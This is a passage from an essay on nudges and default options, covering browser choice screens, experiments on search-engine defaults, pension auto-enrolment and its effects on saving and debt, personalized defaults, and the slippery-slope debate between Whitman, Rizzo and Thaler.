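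The results are compatible because a small browser can double its users without taking many from a large one. A browser that grows from 1 to 2 percent of the market takes only one percentage point from all its rivals combined. The gap between Apple and Android probably arose because Apple showed the screen to existing owners of its devices, whereas Android showed it mainly on new ones. Chrome's icon also usually stayed at the bottom of the Android home screen, even after someone picked another browser.

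Mozilla supplied the Firefox figures and employs two of the study's authors. The figures also don't show which browsers lost users, but they are still better evidence than the count of choices in Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later*, because someone can select a browser and never open it again. Although most people stayed with the market leaders, the old default had evidently kept many people from a browser they were willing to use.

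### Do people choose what they prefer or what they know?

People might stay with Google because they prefer it, because they never think about switching, or because they don't know what the alternative is like. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, separated these explanations in an experiment with 2,354 American desktop users. They randomly assigned participants to different treatments and recorded their searches through a browser extension.

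One group had to say which search engine they wanted and got help setting it up. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users moved to Bing, while 14 percent of the Bing users moved to Google. If the experiment had stopped there, one could have concluded that nearly all Google users had the search engine they preferred.

In another group, the researchers offered most people $10 to change search engines for two weeks, then asked them to choose again without payment. Of the Google users, 58 percent took the $10 and tried Bing, and a third of those stayed with Bing. Both groups made an active choice without being paid for it, but two weeks' experience had changed many people's answers.

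A final group could earn $10 by changing their default for only two days, after which nobody asked them anything. Of the Google users who accepted, 46 percent were still using Bing two months later. When the researchers asked why they had stayed, 38 percent of them said they preferred Bing, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Here the default kept people on Bing, which active choice would have prevented.

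Allcott and colleagues interpret the second group's change of mind as learning, and 66 percent of those who chose to keep Bing said it was better than they had expected. But 57 percent said they had got used to it. Getting used to a product is different from discovering that it is good, and would fit Sugden's view that preferences depend on context. Either way, a choice screen can present two names equally and still favour the one people know.

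The researchers' model supports a remedy that is not neutral. Choice screens on Chrome would add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's market share. Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points, but would cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people strongly prefer Google. If browsers started with Bing and showed a choice screen later, Google would lose 15 points and users would on average be no worse off. A benevolent planner might be satisfied with that average, but a contractarian would still have to tell a devoted Google user what she gets in return for her weeks with Bing.

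### What shuffling cannot do

The political theorist Martin Wilkinson offers a reason to care whether a coin or a person sends the 200 to an option they haven't examined. He argues that manipulation requires somebody who wants to control another person's beliefs or actions in an underhand way. Under a random layout, in a phrase of his that Ivanković and Moles quote, nobody is "under anyone else's control". On this view, a seller who puts E first to catch inattentive customers may be manipulating them, but shuffling the options is not manipulation, even if it sends some of the same customers to E. This answers a complaint about control, but it doesn't help a customer who complains that she got the wrong product.

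Ivanković and Moles reply that many settings can't be randomized. It is hard to say what a random park would be, and they can hardly imagine a doctor randomizing how she describes a diagnosis. In principle, she could toss a coin between "90 percent alive" and "10 percent dead", but Thomas would still hear only one description, and it wouldn't help him that another patient had heard the other. Even if she gave him both, one would have to come first.

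Wilkinson accepts that some framing is essential to making use of information. In his example, "doubles your risk of a stroke" and "raises your risk from 0.001 to 0.002 percent" can both be true, but the second statement includes everything in the first and adds how small the danger is. A doctor who knows this has no reason to choose between them by coin toss.

Ivanković and Moles also doubt that one can imagine a random cafeteria. That seems too pessimistic, since a canteen could swap the two ends of its counter every Monday. Their worry about harmful layouts is more serious. If the shuffle might give the best spot to the iron-enriched food that endangers some customers, somebody must be able to veto that layout, and they ask why a manager who rules out harmful layouts shouldn't also rule out useless ones. A contractarian can answer that the manager could justify vetoing harmful layouts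 even to customers who like the iron-enriched food, since they too would want protection from a food that was dangerous to them. But Jane and the dieticians disagree about whether a layout that sells more cake is useless.

The most common problem with a random list is that it discards useful information. People who search for a pharmacy want the nearest one first, and an AI assistant that listed hotels in random order would leave its user to do the work she had asked it to do. When Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results in one part of their experiment, users rated the results as less relevant. Bing's market share fell by 3.4 points, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some of the people who take the first option in a long list do so because they trust whoever made the list to have put the best answers at the top, and a random order would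 mislead them.

### Which choices suit a neutral rule?

Fairness between options matters most when each option represents someone with a claim to equal treatment. Election candidates have such a claim, and so, to a lesser degree, do firms that must reach their customers through a competitor's device. In both cases the list is short, the choosers want different things, and whoever controls the order may have a stake in the result, so random order works well. Where different people can see different lists, separate shuffles or rotation are better than a single draw, which gives one option the whole advantage.

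If the canteen swaps the ends of its counter every week, it has to justify this by appealing to the customers' interests, because cake has no claim to equal treatment with fruit. The director can tell Jane and a colleague on a diet that she isn't trying to change what either of them eats, and that each will have her preferred layout half the time. Both might accept this reason, but each will also have the wrong layout half the time, and everyone will have to find the food again after each swap.

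For long lists, sorting by the chooser's own criterion is usually better than shuffling, and alphabetical order is enough when people are only looking up a name. Active choice works best when people know the options and the matter can wait until they answer. A phone maker can require owners to pick a browser before they open one, but an employer can't delay the payroll until every new employee has returned the pension form. Tossing a coin for those who never return it would enrol about half of them regardless of their needs.

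## Can one default serve people who differ?

An employer can give the same default to every employee who ignores the pension form. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) argues that this works well when most people would be best off with the same option, such as a cheap index fund. It works less well in a firm that employs both young single parents who are short of cash and older people who need to build up their retirement savings quickly.

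A uniform default can look successful and still suit some people badly. Suppose three employees would save 0, 0 and 9 percent of their pay if left to themselves, and all three stay at a default of 3 percent. Participation rises from one employee to all three, but average saving remains at 3 percent, and the employee who would have chosen to save 9 percent now saves only 3.

### What automatic enrolment does to saving

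In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea first reported the rise in pension participation from 49 to 86 percent that Goldin and Reck later reanalysed. They also found that most participants kept the default contribution rate and investments, a combination hardly anyone had chosen voluntarily. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes their warning that after only a few years, total saving might be lower than if employees had had to enrol themselves.

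In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) tracked saving for longer than early studies had. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, and compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they added up the contributions, assumed a steady return of 5 percent, subtracted cash withdrawals, and calculated the constant contribution rate that would have left the same amount. Extrapolating from the first year, much as early studies did, suggests that the new policies raised saving by 2.6 percent of income. The full calculation gives 0.6 percent. For someone who earns $40,000, the first estimate amounts to $1,040 a year and the second to $240.

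Part of the shortfall arises because employees who weren't nudged raised their own contributions over time and closed much of the gap. Many nudged employees also turned down the automatic increases. In a larger set of 21 plans, 43 percent accepted the first increase and only 29 percent accepted the third. Some left their jobs before their employer's contributions fully belonged to them. Employees who left also cashed out 42 percent of the money in their accounts.

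These losses don't fall evenly. An American under 59½ who cashes out a pension usually pays a 10 percent penalty on top of income tax. If she didn't want to save and leaves before she is entitled to her employer's contributions, automatic enrolment may have cost her money. A colleague who would never have signed up on his own, and who stays for decades, may retire much better off. The 0.6 percent figure is an average that includes both kinds of employee.

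Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nine firms are a small sample. But they cite an administrator's figures for more than two million participants, in which 40 percent of departing workers cashed out everything, so the nine firms are probably not unusual in this respect.

### Pensions and debt

People who put more into a pension have to spend less, save less elsewhere or borrow. When Britain introduced automatic enrolment, the regulator gave small employers effectively random starting dates, based on the last two digits of their payroll tax numbers. *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues, 2024) compares people whose employers enrolled them earlier or later because of this rule. With each month of enrolment, the average employee's pension savings grew by £33 to £39, and unsecured debt, such as overdrafts and personal loans, grew by £7.

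Employers contributed about half of the pension money, so the extra debt equalled roughly half of what employees contributed. Enrolment also made people slightly more likely to have a mortgage. But after 41 months, the share of employees who had defaulted on a loan in the previous six years was 1.6 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been.

Borrowing can be sensible for someone who would lose an employer's contribution by opting out. It is less sensible for someone who goes into overdraft because he hasn't noticed that his take-home pay has fallen. Beshears and colleagues say they cannot easily separate such explanations with their data. The average also doesn't show how the debt is distributed, since it would be the same if every employee had borrowed £7 more a month or if one in ten had borrowed £70 more.

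They also describe a study by Choukhmane and Palmer of later increases in Britain's minimum contribution, from 2 percent to 5 and then 8. For every pound that people lost in take-home pay, they cut their spending by 34 pence and owed 79 pence more on their credit cards. American evidence is more reassuring. *Borrowing to Save?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2022) found little sign of financial distress among civilian employees of the US Army four years after the Army enrolled them. However, its sample was much smaller, and it could not rule out extra debt equal to 28 percent of the extra contributions.

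### When the average improves and people do worse

A nudge may also affect the wrong people. In *Nudges that hurt those already hurting*, Thunström, Gilbert and Jones Ritten (2018) ran a laboratory test of a nudge meant to curb spending, which reminded people what else they could do with their money. They distinguished spendthrifts, who feel too little pain when paying, from tightwads, who feel too much and spend less than is good for them. According to Thunström, the reminder had no effect on the spendthrifts and made the tightwads spend even less.

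A hypothetical example shows how a result like this can mislead an evaluator. Suppose a spendthrift spends 3 more than is best for him, a tightwad spends 1 less than is best for her, and the harm to each equals the square of the error. They overspend by 1 on average, and the total harm is 9 + 1 = 10. Then a reminder leads the tightwad to spend 2 less, so she now underspends by 3, while the spendthrift still overspends by 3. The average error has fallen to zero, but the total harm has risen to 9 + 9 = 18.

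The average squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance, which measures how widely the errors are spread. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, show that evaluating a nudge requires considering its effect on that spread as well as on the average. In their experiments, fuel economy labels reduced purchases of inefficient cars and health labels reduced purchases of sugary drinks, but Allcott and colleagues conclude that the labels may still have lowered welfare. The problem therefore applies to labels as well as defaults.

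### A savings default for 100 employees

A hypothetical firm with 100 employees is choosing a default savings rate. The best rate is 3 percent for 60 of them and 10 percent for the other 40. Each percentage point of mismatch lowers an employee's welfare by 1 unit, and opting out lowers it by 5, so employees opt out only if the default is more than 5 points from their best rate.

- With a default of 3 percent, the 60 lose nothing. The 40 would lose 7 each by staying, so they leave at a cost of 5 each. The total is 200.
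- With a default of 10 percent, the 40 lose nothing and the 60 leave. The total is 300.
- With a default of 6 percent, the 60 lose 3 each and the 40 lose 4 each. Nobody finds it worth leaving, and the total is 340.

The compromise is the worst of the three defaults, yet Thaler and Sunstein's test of fewest opt-outs would select it. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, in *Optimal Default Options*, show that weighted versions of this test come close to the best default in certain limiting cases, if the designer and the choosers agree on what the activity is worth. In the example, even the unweighted test works if opting out costs only 2, because all 100 employees then leave a default of 6 percent and only 40 leave a default of 3 percent.

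The employer could instead set a personalized default, using data about each employee to predict which rate suits that person. If each prediction is right with probability *q*, and employees who get the wrong rate opt out at a cost of 5 each, the expected total cost is 500(1 − *q*). This is less than the 200 under the 3 percent default if *q* is above 0.6. She could also require an active choice. If everyone then picks the right rate, this beats the 3 percent default as long as choosing costs each person less than 2.

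The second and third rows of the table each change one assumption.

| | Total with a default of 3 | Total with a default of 6 | Total with a default of 10 | Personalized default is best if right for more than | Active choice is best if it costs each person less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | 340 | 300 | 60% | 2 |
| Opting out costs 8 | 280 | 340 | 420 | 60% | 2.8 |
| 3 percent suits 90 people, 10 percent suits 10 | 50 | 310 | 450 | 90% | 0.5 |

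The last two columns compare each alternative only with the best uniform default. Making it harder to opt out strengthens the case for asking people, but it doesn't change how accurate the predictions must be. An employer who gives everyone 3 percent is already right for 60 of the 100 employees, so predictions from her data must be right for more than 60. Improving on a single default gets harder as employees become more alike.

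### People who keep meaning to leave

The example assumes that employees opt out as soon as it is worthwhile, but Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, an employee whose best rate is *s* loses κ(*s* − *d*)² in each period she stays at a default of *d*, where κ is a constant. The hassle of opting out varies from one period to the next, so waiting for a quiet week can be sensible. But she also gives extra weight to the present, which makes today's paperwork seem worse than next month's, so she may wait too long.

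People close to the default lose little by staying, and people far from it leave at once. Those in between can do worst, because the mismatch hurts them without being bad enough to make them act. A planner in the model therefore has three kinds of policy to consider:

1. A default in the middle of the range is best if people's needs are similar and they procrastinate little.
2. A default towards one end can be best if their needs vary but they still procrastinate little. Some people are then near it, and others are so far away that they leave immediately.
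3. Active choice is best if their needs vary widely and they procrastinate a great deal.

The default of 3 percent in the example resembles the second policy, since it suits 60 people and drives the other 40 out.

How much any of these policies costs depends on why people stay with the default. Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov compared pension defaults in 2015 under several explanations, including real costs of opting out, procrastination and inattention. In the example above, if employees dread the paperwork as though it cost 5 when it really costs 1, the default of 3 percent costs only 40 in total, while the default of 6 percent still costs 340. Choi and colleagues describe a model by Choukhmane in which switching costs an employee $250, though filling in a form may not really be that unpleasant.

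Carroll and colleagues also found a natural experiment in active choice at one company. Until November 1997, the company required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan, and only 5 percent failed to do so. It then replaced the form with a telephone line that employees could call if they wanted to join. Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher among employees hired under the old system than among those hired later. Within three months, the earlier group chose savings rates about as high as those the later group took up to thirty months to reach.

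The gains went to people who would otherwise have put the decision off. In the bottom quarter of the distribution, balances were much larger under active choice, while near the top they were almost identical. Active choice therefore helped people who tend to delay without lowering keen savers to a common rate, the danger Madrian and Shea saw in automatic enrolment. But some people don't know enough to choose well, so Carroll and colleagues think active choice is better suited to deciding how much to save than what to invest in, where they would keep a clear default.

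### Predicting what each person needs

In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), Sunstein argues at length for personalized defaults on the grounds that they can suit different people without making each of them decide. The legal scholars Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz proposed something similar for contracts and inheritance in 2014. A sample of people would study the possible terms carefully and choose among them, and everyone else would get by default what the people most like them had chosen.

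Simple tailored defaults are already common. Target retirement funds change their mix of investments as the saver's expected retirement approaches, so the default depends on age. By 2007, half of American plans with automatic enrolment used them. Tailoring can also improve other nudges. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, studied reports that compare households' energy use with their neighbours'. The reports raised welfare overall, but by less than the usual evaluations suggest, because those evaluations ignore costs to recipients. Using predictions to decide who should get a report would have doubled the welfare gain.

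Savings rates are harder to predict than retirement dates. Carroll and colleagues list reasons why people's best rates differ, including inheritances, a spouse's savings, past investment returns and children. To get *q* well above 0.6, an employer might have to know whether an employee expects money from her parents and how much her husband has saved. Many people would rather fill in a form than tell their employer this. The same information could also help an insurer identify customers who are unlikely to leave an expensive plan.

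An employer who relies on less intimate data may reproduce old inequalities. If women at a firm have saved less because the firm paid them less, a program trained on the firm's records may set a lower default savings rate for a newly hired woman than for a man with the same salary and plans. Personalized defaults are rare in pensions partly because employers worry about the legal consequences of treating employees differently.

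Even a person's own past behaviour can be a misleading guide to her preferences. American workers who change jobs often restart at the lowest contribution rate, and Choi and colleagues suggest carrying high rates over automatically from one job to the next. This would help someone who had chosen 10 percent and would otherwise drop back to 3 percent. But if she had reached 10 percent only through automatic increases she never noticed, the new employer would be treating her inertia as a preference.

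A good prediction also removes a chance to learn. An employee who has to pick a savings rate may find out what her employer contributes and how much she is likely to need. If the default is about right, she has little reason to find out, and is less likely to notice when it stops being right, for instance after a divorce. The loss is minor if she has better things to do, but serious if she will eventually have to manage the money herself.

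### Instructions instead of predictions

The calculations so far depend on 3 and 10 percent being facts about the employees that somebody else can know. The planner in Carroll and colleagues' model knows the distribution of best rates but not any individual's. She also ignores the employees' impatience when measuring their welfare. If employees have no best rate independent of the default, just as Mary seems to have no best health plan, nobody can calculate the mismatch.

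A contractarian has a further objection even if the rates are known. If the predictions are right for 80 percent of each group, the total loss falls from 200 to 100, and 32 of the 40 people who need to save 10 percent are better off than with a uniform default of 3. But 12 of the 60 who had the right rate before get the wrong one and lose 5 each. Before the predictions are made, each of the 60 faces a one-in-five chance of this loss and has nothing to gain.

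In principle, the winners could compensate the losers, as the neighbours did with the street lamp. Each of the 40 expects to gain 4. If each gave up 2, each of the 60 would receive about 1.33, more than their expected loss of 1. But to collect the payments, the employer would have to know who the 40 are, and then she could give each of them the right default instead.

Building the default from an employee's own instructions can avoid much of this difficulty. Edna, who always meant to join her pension plan, might ask to contribute enough to get everything her employer will add, but never so much that her monthly pay falls below $3,000, and to stop if she is overdrawn. The payroll office, or software acting for Edna, would work out the rate each month. The result might be the same 7 percent that a statistical prediction would give, but it would be based on Edna's instructions.

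An employer who predicts Edna's rate has to claim that 7 percent is good for her because it suited people like her, while one who follows her instructions has to claim only that her rules imply 7 percent. Edna can check the second claim herself, and if the rate is wrong, she can see whether the office misapplied a rule or she forgot to mention something. She has also agreed to be steered in this way. Sunstein's comparison with a satellite navigation device fits her default because she has entered the destination, but it fits a predicted default only if the employer has guessed the destination correctly.

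Writing instructions takes more thought than ticking a box, but Edna could keep using them when she changes jobs. If writing them takes 6 units of effort and they last for four jobs, that is 1.5 per job, below the threshold of 2 in the original example. She would avoid restarting at the lowest rate each time, and wouldn't have to let a new employer study her past behaviour.

However, Edna's rule may depend on how the form is worded, and a rule that suited her at 30 may be wrong at 50. The form could require her to confirm or change her answers on a set date. Statistical predictions could still be useful if the employer told her what people in similar circumstances had chosen and let her decide whether the comparison was relevant.

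Some employees will never give instructions, just as 5 percent never returned the form at the company that required one. The employer still needs a default for them, and an estimate of what suits most people may be the best basis she has. But she can make that default easy to leave and keep asking what they want. She would then apply her estimate only to people who had not yet answered.

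## Do nudges lead to harder forms of paternalism?

An employer might enroll workers in a pension by default and let them opt out in ten minutes. The employer could later require an hour-long meeting before anyone opts out, or a legislature could abolish the opt-out. Critics who fear this can accept that the original default did no harm and still object that it makes such stricter measures more likely.

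### What a slippery-slope argument has to show

Whitman and Rizzo argued in *Paternalist Slopes* (2007) that the people who adopt a mild policy may not be the ones who later decide whether to adopt a harsh one. The legislators who pass a mild law will leave office, and their successors may ignore distinctions that seemed obvious at the time. This answers a common dismissal of slippery-slope arguments, that we can do the right thing now and refuse to do the wrong thing later. A critic therefore has to show that adopting the mild policy makes the harsh one more likely, and by what process, but not that the mild policy logically implies the harsh one.

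Suppose a nudge does 10 units of good, and a later ban would do 200 units of harm. If the nudge raises the chance of the ban from 5 to 8 percent, the added expected harm is 0.03 × 200 = 6, and the nudge is still worth having. If it raises the chance to 12 percent, the added expected harm is 14, which is more than the good it does. A ban that would have passed anyway doesn't count against the nudge. Whitman and Rizzo accept that the slippery slope is not a "knock-down argument", because large enough benefits can justify the risk.

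### Five mechanisms

They describe five processes that could turn mild paternalism into something harder. One works through altered economic incentives. A tax on fatty food is meant to charge people today for harm they would otherwise leave to their future selves. But someone who neglects his future health may also neglect his future finances, and keep buying the food on a credit card. The resulting debt would give the government a new reason to intervene in how people borrow and save.

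Enforcement needs arise when a policy falls short of its goal. If automatic enrolment leaves total saving unchanged, officials may raise the default contribution. If more employees then opt out, somebody may propose making the plan compulsory. A policy can also fall short because people make less effort themselves. *Little Brother Is Watching You*, Rizzo and Whitman's longer 2009 article, cites an experiment by Fishbach and Trope in which students could take a test of their mental abilities late at night. Unpaid students thought the test more important than students paid $20 did, and set themselves a larger penalty for missing it. If a tax on junk food weakens people's own efforts in the same way, officials may conclude that the tax is too low. But taking a test is very different from paying a tax, and the experiment did not measure anyone's support for further intervention.

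Deference to authority matters because voters rarely have time to study a policy. They may trust the experts behind it, or take an existing law as evidence that such laws are acceptable. Thaler and Sunstein treat widespread obesity as a sign of poor choices in both of their 2003 articles, but they add in only one of them that rational people also care about taste. A voter who reads only the other could conclude that scientists have established health as the sole test of a good diet, which would justify far more intrusive policies than moving the fruit in a cafeteria.

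People also prefer simple principles to complicated ones. A legislature may require motorcycle helmets partly to protect riders from their own mistakes and partly because injured riders cost the public money. If people later forget about the money, they may cite the law as a precedent for restricting something that costs nobody else anything. Rizzo and Whitman find a similar simplification in the work of the economist Colin Camerer and his colleagues, who would approve a policy if

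*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0,

where *p* is the share of people who are irrational, *B* is what each of them gains, and *C* is what everyone else loses. Camerer and his colleagues then wrote that such a policy is probably beneficial as long as *p* is positive. That doesn't follow. If 10 percent of people gain 50 each and 90 percent lose 10 each, the average result is 5 − 9 = −4. They corrected the impression in their next paragraph, but a busy legislator might not read that far.

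The last mechanism is a reframed status quo. In an experiment by Simonson and Tversky, people split about evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-range one, but more of them chose the mid-range camera when an expensive one was also on offer. Supporters of nudging likewise present it as a middle way between doing nothing and compulsion. In Cato Unbound's *The Rise of the New Paternalism*, the opening essay of a 2010 online debate, Whitman imagines how the middle could move:

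1. The law requires employers to enrol everyone in a pension, with an opt-out.
2. It adds automatic increases in contributions, still with an opt-out.
3. It removes the opt-out but lets employees choose their investments.
4. It sets minimum contributions and restricts the investments too.

After each step, the existing law looks like the minimum, and the next step looks moderate. The comparison with cameras is imperfect, because a legislature can also repeal a law. As long as some party proposes repeal, the existing default can be the middle option.

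### Vague errors and fallible officials

On this account, slippery slopes are most dangerous where nobody can say exactly where to stop. If no fact settles how patient a person ought to be, a government that corrects impatience can demand a little more patience each time. Whitman and Rizzo give another example, a proposal by Sunstein and the legal scholar Christine Jolls to make firms tell customers true stories about accidents involving their products. Somebody would have to decide how frightening the stories should be, and after each new accident a judge might well think the last story had not been frightening enough.

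Rizzo and Whitman blame Sunstein and Thaler for removing one possible line between nudges and harder paternalism. Sunstein and Thaler had written of the cost of exercising choice that "here there is a continuum rather than a sharp dichotomy", and had pointed out that even people who must wear motorcycle helmets can decide to risk the penalty. Whitman objects that measuring freedom by this cost ignores who imposes it. By that measure, a ten-cent tax on Twinkies would count as more libertarian than living 20 miles from the nearest shop that sells them.

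Officials may also share the biases they want to correct. A legislator facing re-election may care more about this year's benefits than about what a law makes possible in ten years. She may picture a chain-smoker when she votes on a cigarette tax, without asking how many smokers are like him. She may also neglect scale, as people did in an experiment where they would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000.

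Rizzo and Whitman call this the most tentative part of their case, because nobody had tested these biases in the settings they describe and some may offset others. Status quo bias, for instance, could make officials reluctant to go beyond an existing nudge. They think lobbying would also help push policy towards more paternalism. Investment firms want people to save more, and makers of weight-loss drugs want doctors to classify more people as overweight. But tobacco and soft-drink companies also lobby for fewer restrictions.

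### Thaler asks for evidence

In his first reply in the 2010 debate on Cato Unbound, Thaler diagnosed Whitman with "bathmophobia", an abnormal fear of slopes, and asked for evidence of a slippery slope. He argued that Prohibition had not led to a series of other paternalistic laws, and that Americans had repealed it after seeing how it worked. Smoking laws had become steadily stricter, he said, but mainly to protect other people. He compared Whitman to opponents of an all-volunteer army, who had predicted that turning soldiers into mercenaries would end in disaster, and said that people should judge proposals on their merits.

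In Cato Unbound's *The Argument Clinic* (2010), Thaler added that firms had been automatically enrolling employees for over a decade without anyone being forced to become a vegan or run marathons. He also asked why people would overlook small changes in only one direction. Marijuana laws had been loosening, and he and Sunstein were looking for ways to replace bans with nudges.

Whitman replied in *My Fears Affirmed* (Cato Unbound, 2010) that Prohibition came at the bottom of a slippery slope, after years of paternalistic laws and campaigning. The legal scholar Jonathan Klick, also in Cato Unbound (2010), noted that Prohibition's supporters had exploited nationalist feeling, since German Americans owned many of the breweries. Prohibition is therefore a poor test for either side, because hostility to Germans could have helped bring about a ban regardless of any milder laws that came before.

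In Cato Unbound's *Intentions versus Consequences* (2010), Whitman wrote that the slippery slope would operate largely independently of what Thaler intended. This was a prediction. In a blog post after the debate, *New Paternalism* (2010), he said he did not claim that the slope had already occurred, since the policies were still fairly new.

### Is the opt-out a stopping point?

Thaler and Sunstein had already answered the objection in *Nudge*. They argued that their requirement to preserve freedom of choice makes the slope less steep, and that any remaining danger should not stop people from adopting good proposals. This fits Sunstein's later advice to discuss particular nudges rather than nudging in general. Judging each case separately is sensible when the cases are independent, but Whitman disputes that they are. If a default makes compulsion more likely, that counts against the default.

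The requirement to preserve choice is more promising, because anyone can check whether a law still has an opt-out. However, Rizzo and Whitman point out that Thaler and Sunstein themselves supported some rules without one, such as cooling-off periods that buyers cannot waive. An opt-out can also become harder to use without being removed. Whitman's blog post recounts a story from the economist David Friedman about a private college whose optional contributions to certain causes became compulsory in practice. Friedman thought the people in charge felt free to make refusing more and more difficult because they believed they were doing good.

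A stricter stopping point would therefore guarantee the right to leave and limit how burdensome leaving can be. Under the opportunity criterion, an extra hour of paperwork would be a loss if nothing else became easier. A contractarian could add that Edna, who asked for a pension default she could leave in ten minutes, has not agreed to one that takes an hour, so her employer would have to ask her again before changing it. Rizzo and Whitman prefer two simple lines, one between private and public decisions and one between voluntary and coercive ones. They concede that such rules would permit some paternalism that nudgers dislike and forbid some that nudgers favour.

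In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that people's errors of judgement justify going beyond nudges to coercive measures, including a ban on cigarettes. Her book shows that someone who accepts the behavioural findings can argue for hard paternalism, but it does not show that nudges lead to it. Her argument rests on the findings, and would be just as strong or weak if no government had ever nudged anyone.

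### From warning labels to smoking bans

Tobacco is the critics' best historical example. After the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, American governments brought in health warnings, higher taxes and a ban on television advertising. In 1973, regulators required airlines to seat smokers separately. They banned smoking on flights of under two hours in 1988, and extended the ban to domestic flights generally in 1990 and to international flights in 2000. California banned smoking in restaurants and bars, and some of its towns later banned it on beaches and in blocks of flats.

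Thaler is right that the main reason for banning smoking on planes was to protect bystanders. But Rizzo and Whitman show that the reasons changed after researchers found that the bans also led smokers to smoke less. Health officials began to recommend bans partly for that purpose, and some campaigners hardly mentioned bystanders. Protecting bystanders is a weaker reason for banning smoking on a beach than in an aircraft cabin.

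Some of the earlier steps probably did help cause later ones. Separate seating on a plane, for example, does not keep smoke away from other passengers, so its failure was an obvious argument for a ban. It is much harder to show that warning labels, the measure closest to a nudge, led to the bans. Growing evidence of harm and a falling number of smokers could have produced the same sequence if governments started with the measures that met the least resistance.

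Generational sales bans go further by forbidding shops ever to sell tobacco to people born after a certain date, so the minimum age in effect rises by a year every year. This fits Whitman's fear of small steps unusually well, although the legislature approves all the steps at once. The policy has spread since New Zealand passed such a law in 2022 for people born from 2009 onwards. Britain's government adopted the idea as policy in 2023, and the Maldives began enforcing a ban in November 2025 for people born from 2007 onwards. However, a new government in New Zealand repealed its law in 2024 before the ban took effect, which shows that a country can also abandon the policy.

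### From default pensions to compulsory ones

Pensions are a better test, because automatic enrolment is the standard example of a nudge and Whitman predicted what would follow it. The United States has since taken the first two steps he predicted. A 2022 law requires most new workplace plans, from 2025, to enrol employees automatically and to raise their contributions by one percentage point a year until they reach at least 10 percent.

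The success of voluntary automatic enrolment very likely contributed to this law, since Congress was copying what many firms had already tried. But legislators may have learned from experience that the policy worked, rather than lost sight of where they meant to stop. Employers can no longer choose not to enrol people, a loss of freedom that Rizzo and Whitman accuse Sunstein and Thaler of ignoring. Employees can still opt out, so Congress did not take Whitman's third step.

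The original legislation for Britain's minimum contribution already provided for the increases to 8 percent, phased in over several years, so they were not a case of a smaller default leading a later government to want a bigger one. Australia has compelled employers to pay into their workers' pensions since 1992, more than a decade before Thaler and Sunstein's first articles on libertarian paternalism. Countries can clearly adopt compulsion without trying nudges first, so a compulsory pension that follows a default is weak evidence that the default caused it.

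### Nudges that displace stronger policies

A nudge could also make a harder policy less likely, by persuading people that the problem is already being solved. Some critics on the other side of the debate had long suspected this. According to *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, Thaler complained in 2017 that this claim lacked evidence too, since the only reference given for it was a newspaper article by George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel. Loewenstein, David Hagmann and Emily Ho then ran six experiments to test it.

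In the first experiment, 201 people considered a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a nudge making renewable electricity the default for households. When they could only accept or reject the tax, 70 percent supported it. When they could also choose the nudge, support for the tax fell to 55 percent. The sample was small, and the true drop could have been anywhere from 2 to 29 percentage points. A larger experiment with 802 people used a harsher description of the tax. Support fell from 45 to 26 percent when the green nudge was available, but was 44 percent when the nudge concerned retirement saving. The nudge seems to have reduced support for the tax only when both addressed the same problem, so people were not simply avoiding a second policy.

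A carbon tax mainly protects other people, so those results are weak evidence about paternalism. In a more relevant experiment, participants considered both a retirement savings default and an expansion of Social Security, the compulsory American state pension. Support for the expansion was 59 percent among those who considered it first, but 41 percent among those who had first decided on the default. Whitman's slope would predict higher support in the second group. In a similar test on graduates of a public policy school, the figures were 64 and 54 percent, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

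All these choices were hypothetical, and people made them within minutes of hearing about the policies. Someone who has lived with a default for ten years may think differently. The effect was also easy to remove. When the researchers told people how little the green nudge would reduce emissions, 72 percent supported the carbon tax, compared with 60 percent of those who heard about the nudge but not its small effect. Support for the nudge itself hardly changed.

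Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, reviews this and related research and concludes that such displacement is often small and can be avoided. It is less likely when the behaviour and the policy seem similar, or when campaigners present both as steps towards the same goal. Raimi suggests that people persuaded to buy a fuel-efficient car may even become more willing to support fuel efficiency mandates. She offers this as advice to supporters of stronger climate policies, but it is roughly what Whitman fears. Whether a nudge makes a mandate more or less popular may depend on how the nudge's supporters describe it.

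In 2022, Loewenstein and the psychologist Nick Chater argued more broadly that behavioural scientists, by concentrating on individuals' weaknesses, had helped to divert attention from systemic reforms such as taxes and regulation. They added that companies which oppose regulation have an interest in presenting social problems as matters of individual behaviour. If so, some of the most powerful lobbyists push policy towards nudges and away from mandates, contrary to what Rizzo and Whitman expect.

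Defenders of nudging can reply that governments often nudge because a stronger policy has already failed. Raimi notes that supporters of behavioural climate programmes recommended them partly as a way around political gridlock. In that case, governments nudge because there is no carbon tax, and removing the nudge would not produce one.

### What would settle the question?

Comparing places that nudge with places that don't would be misleading, because voters who like paternalism may choose both defaults and bans. A good test needs nudges that reached people at different times for reasons unrelated to their politics. The effectively random starting dates in Britain's pension reform nearly met this condition. Researchers could have asked employees on both sides of those dates whether the state should abolish the opt-out. They would have needed about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80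 percent chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points.

Such a survey would show whether living with a default changes what voters want, but not whether it changes what officials or lobbyists do. To study officials and lobbyists, researchers would have to follow many governments for a decade or more after they adopted a nudge, and compare them with similar governments that narrowly failed to adopt one. They would need to list in advance which later laws counted as harder paternalism, and record repeals as well as new restrictions. They would also have to measure each year how long it takes to opt out, since a default can become nearly compulsory without any change in the law.

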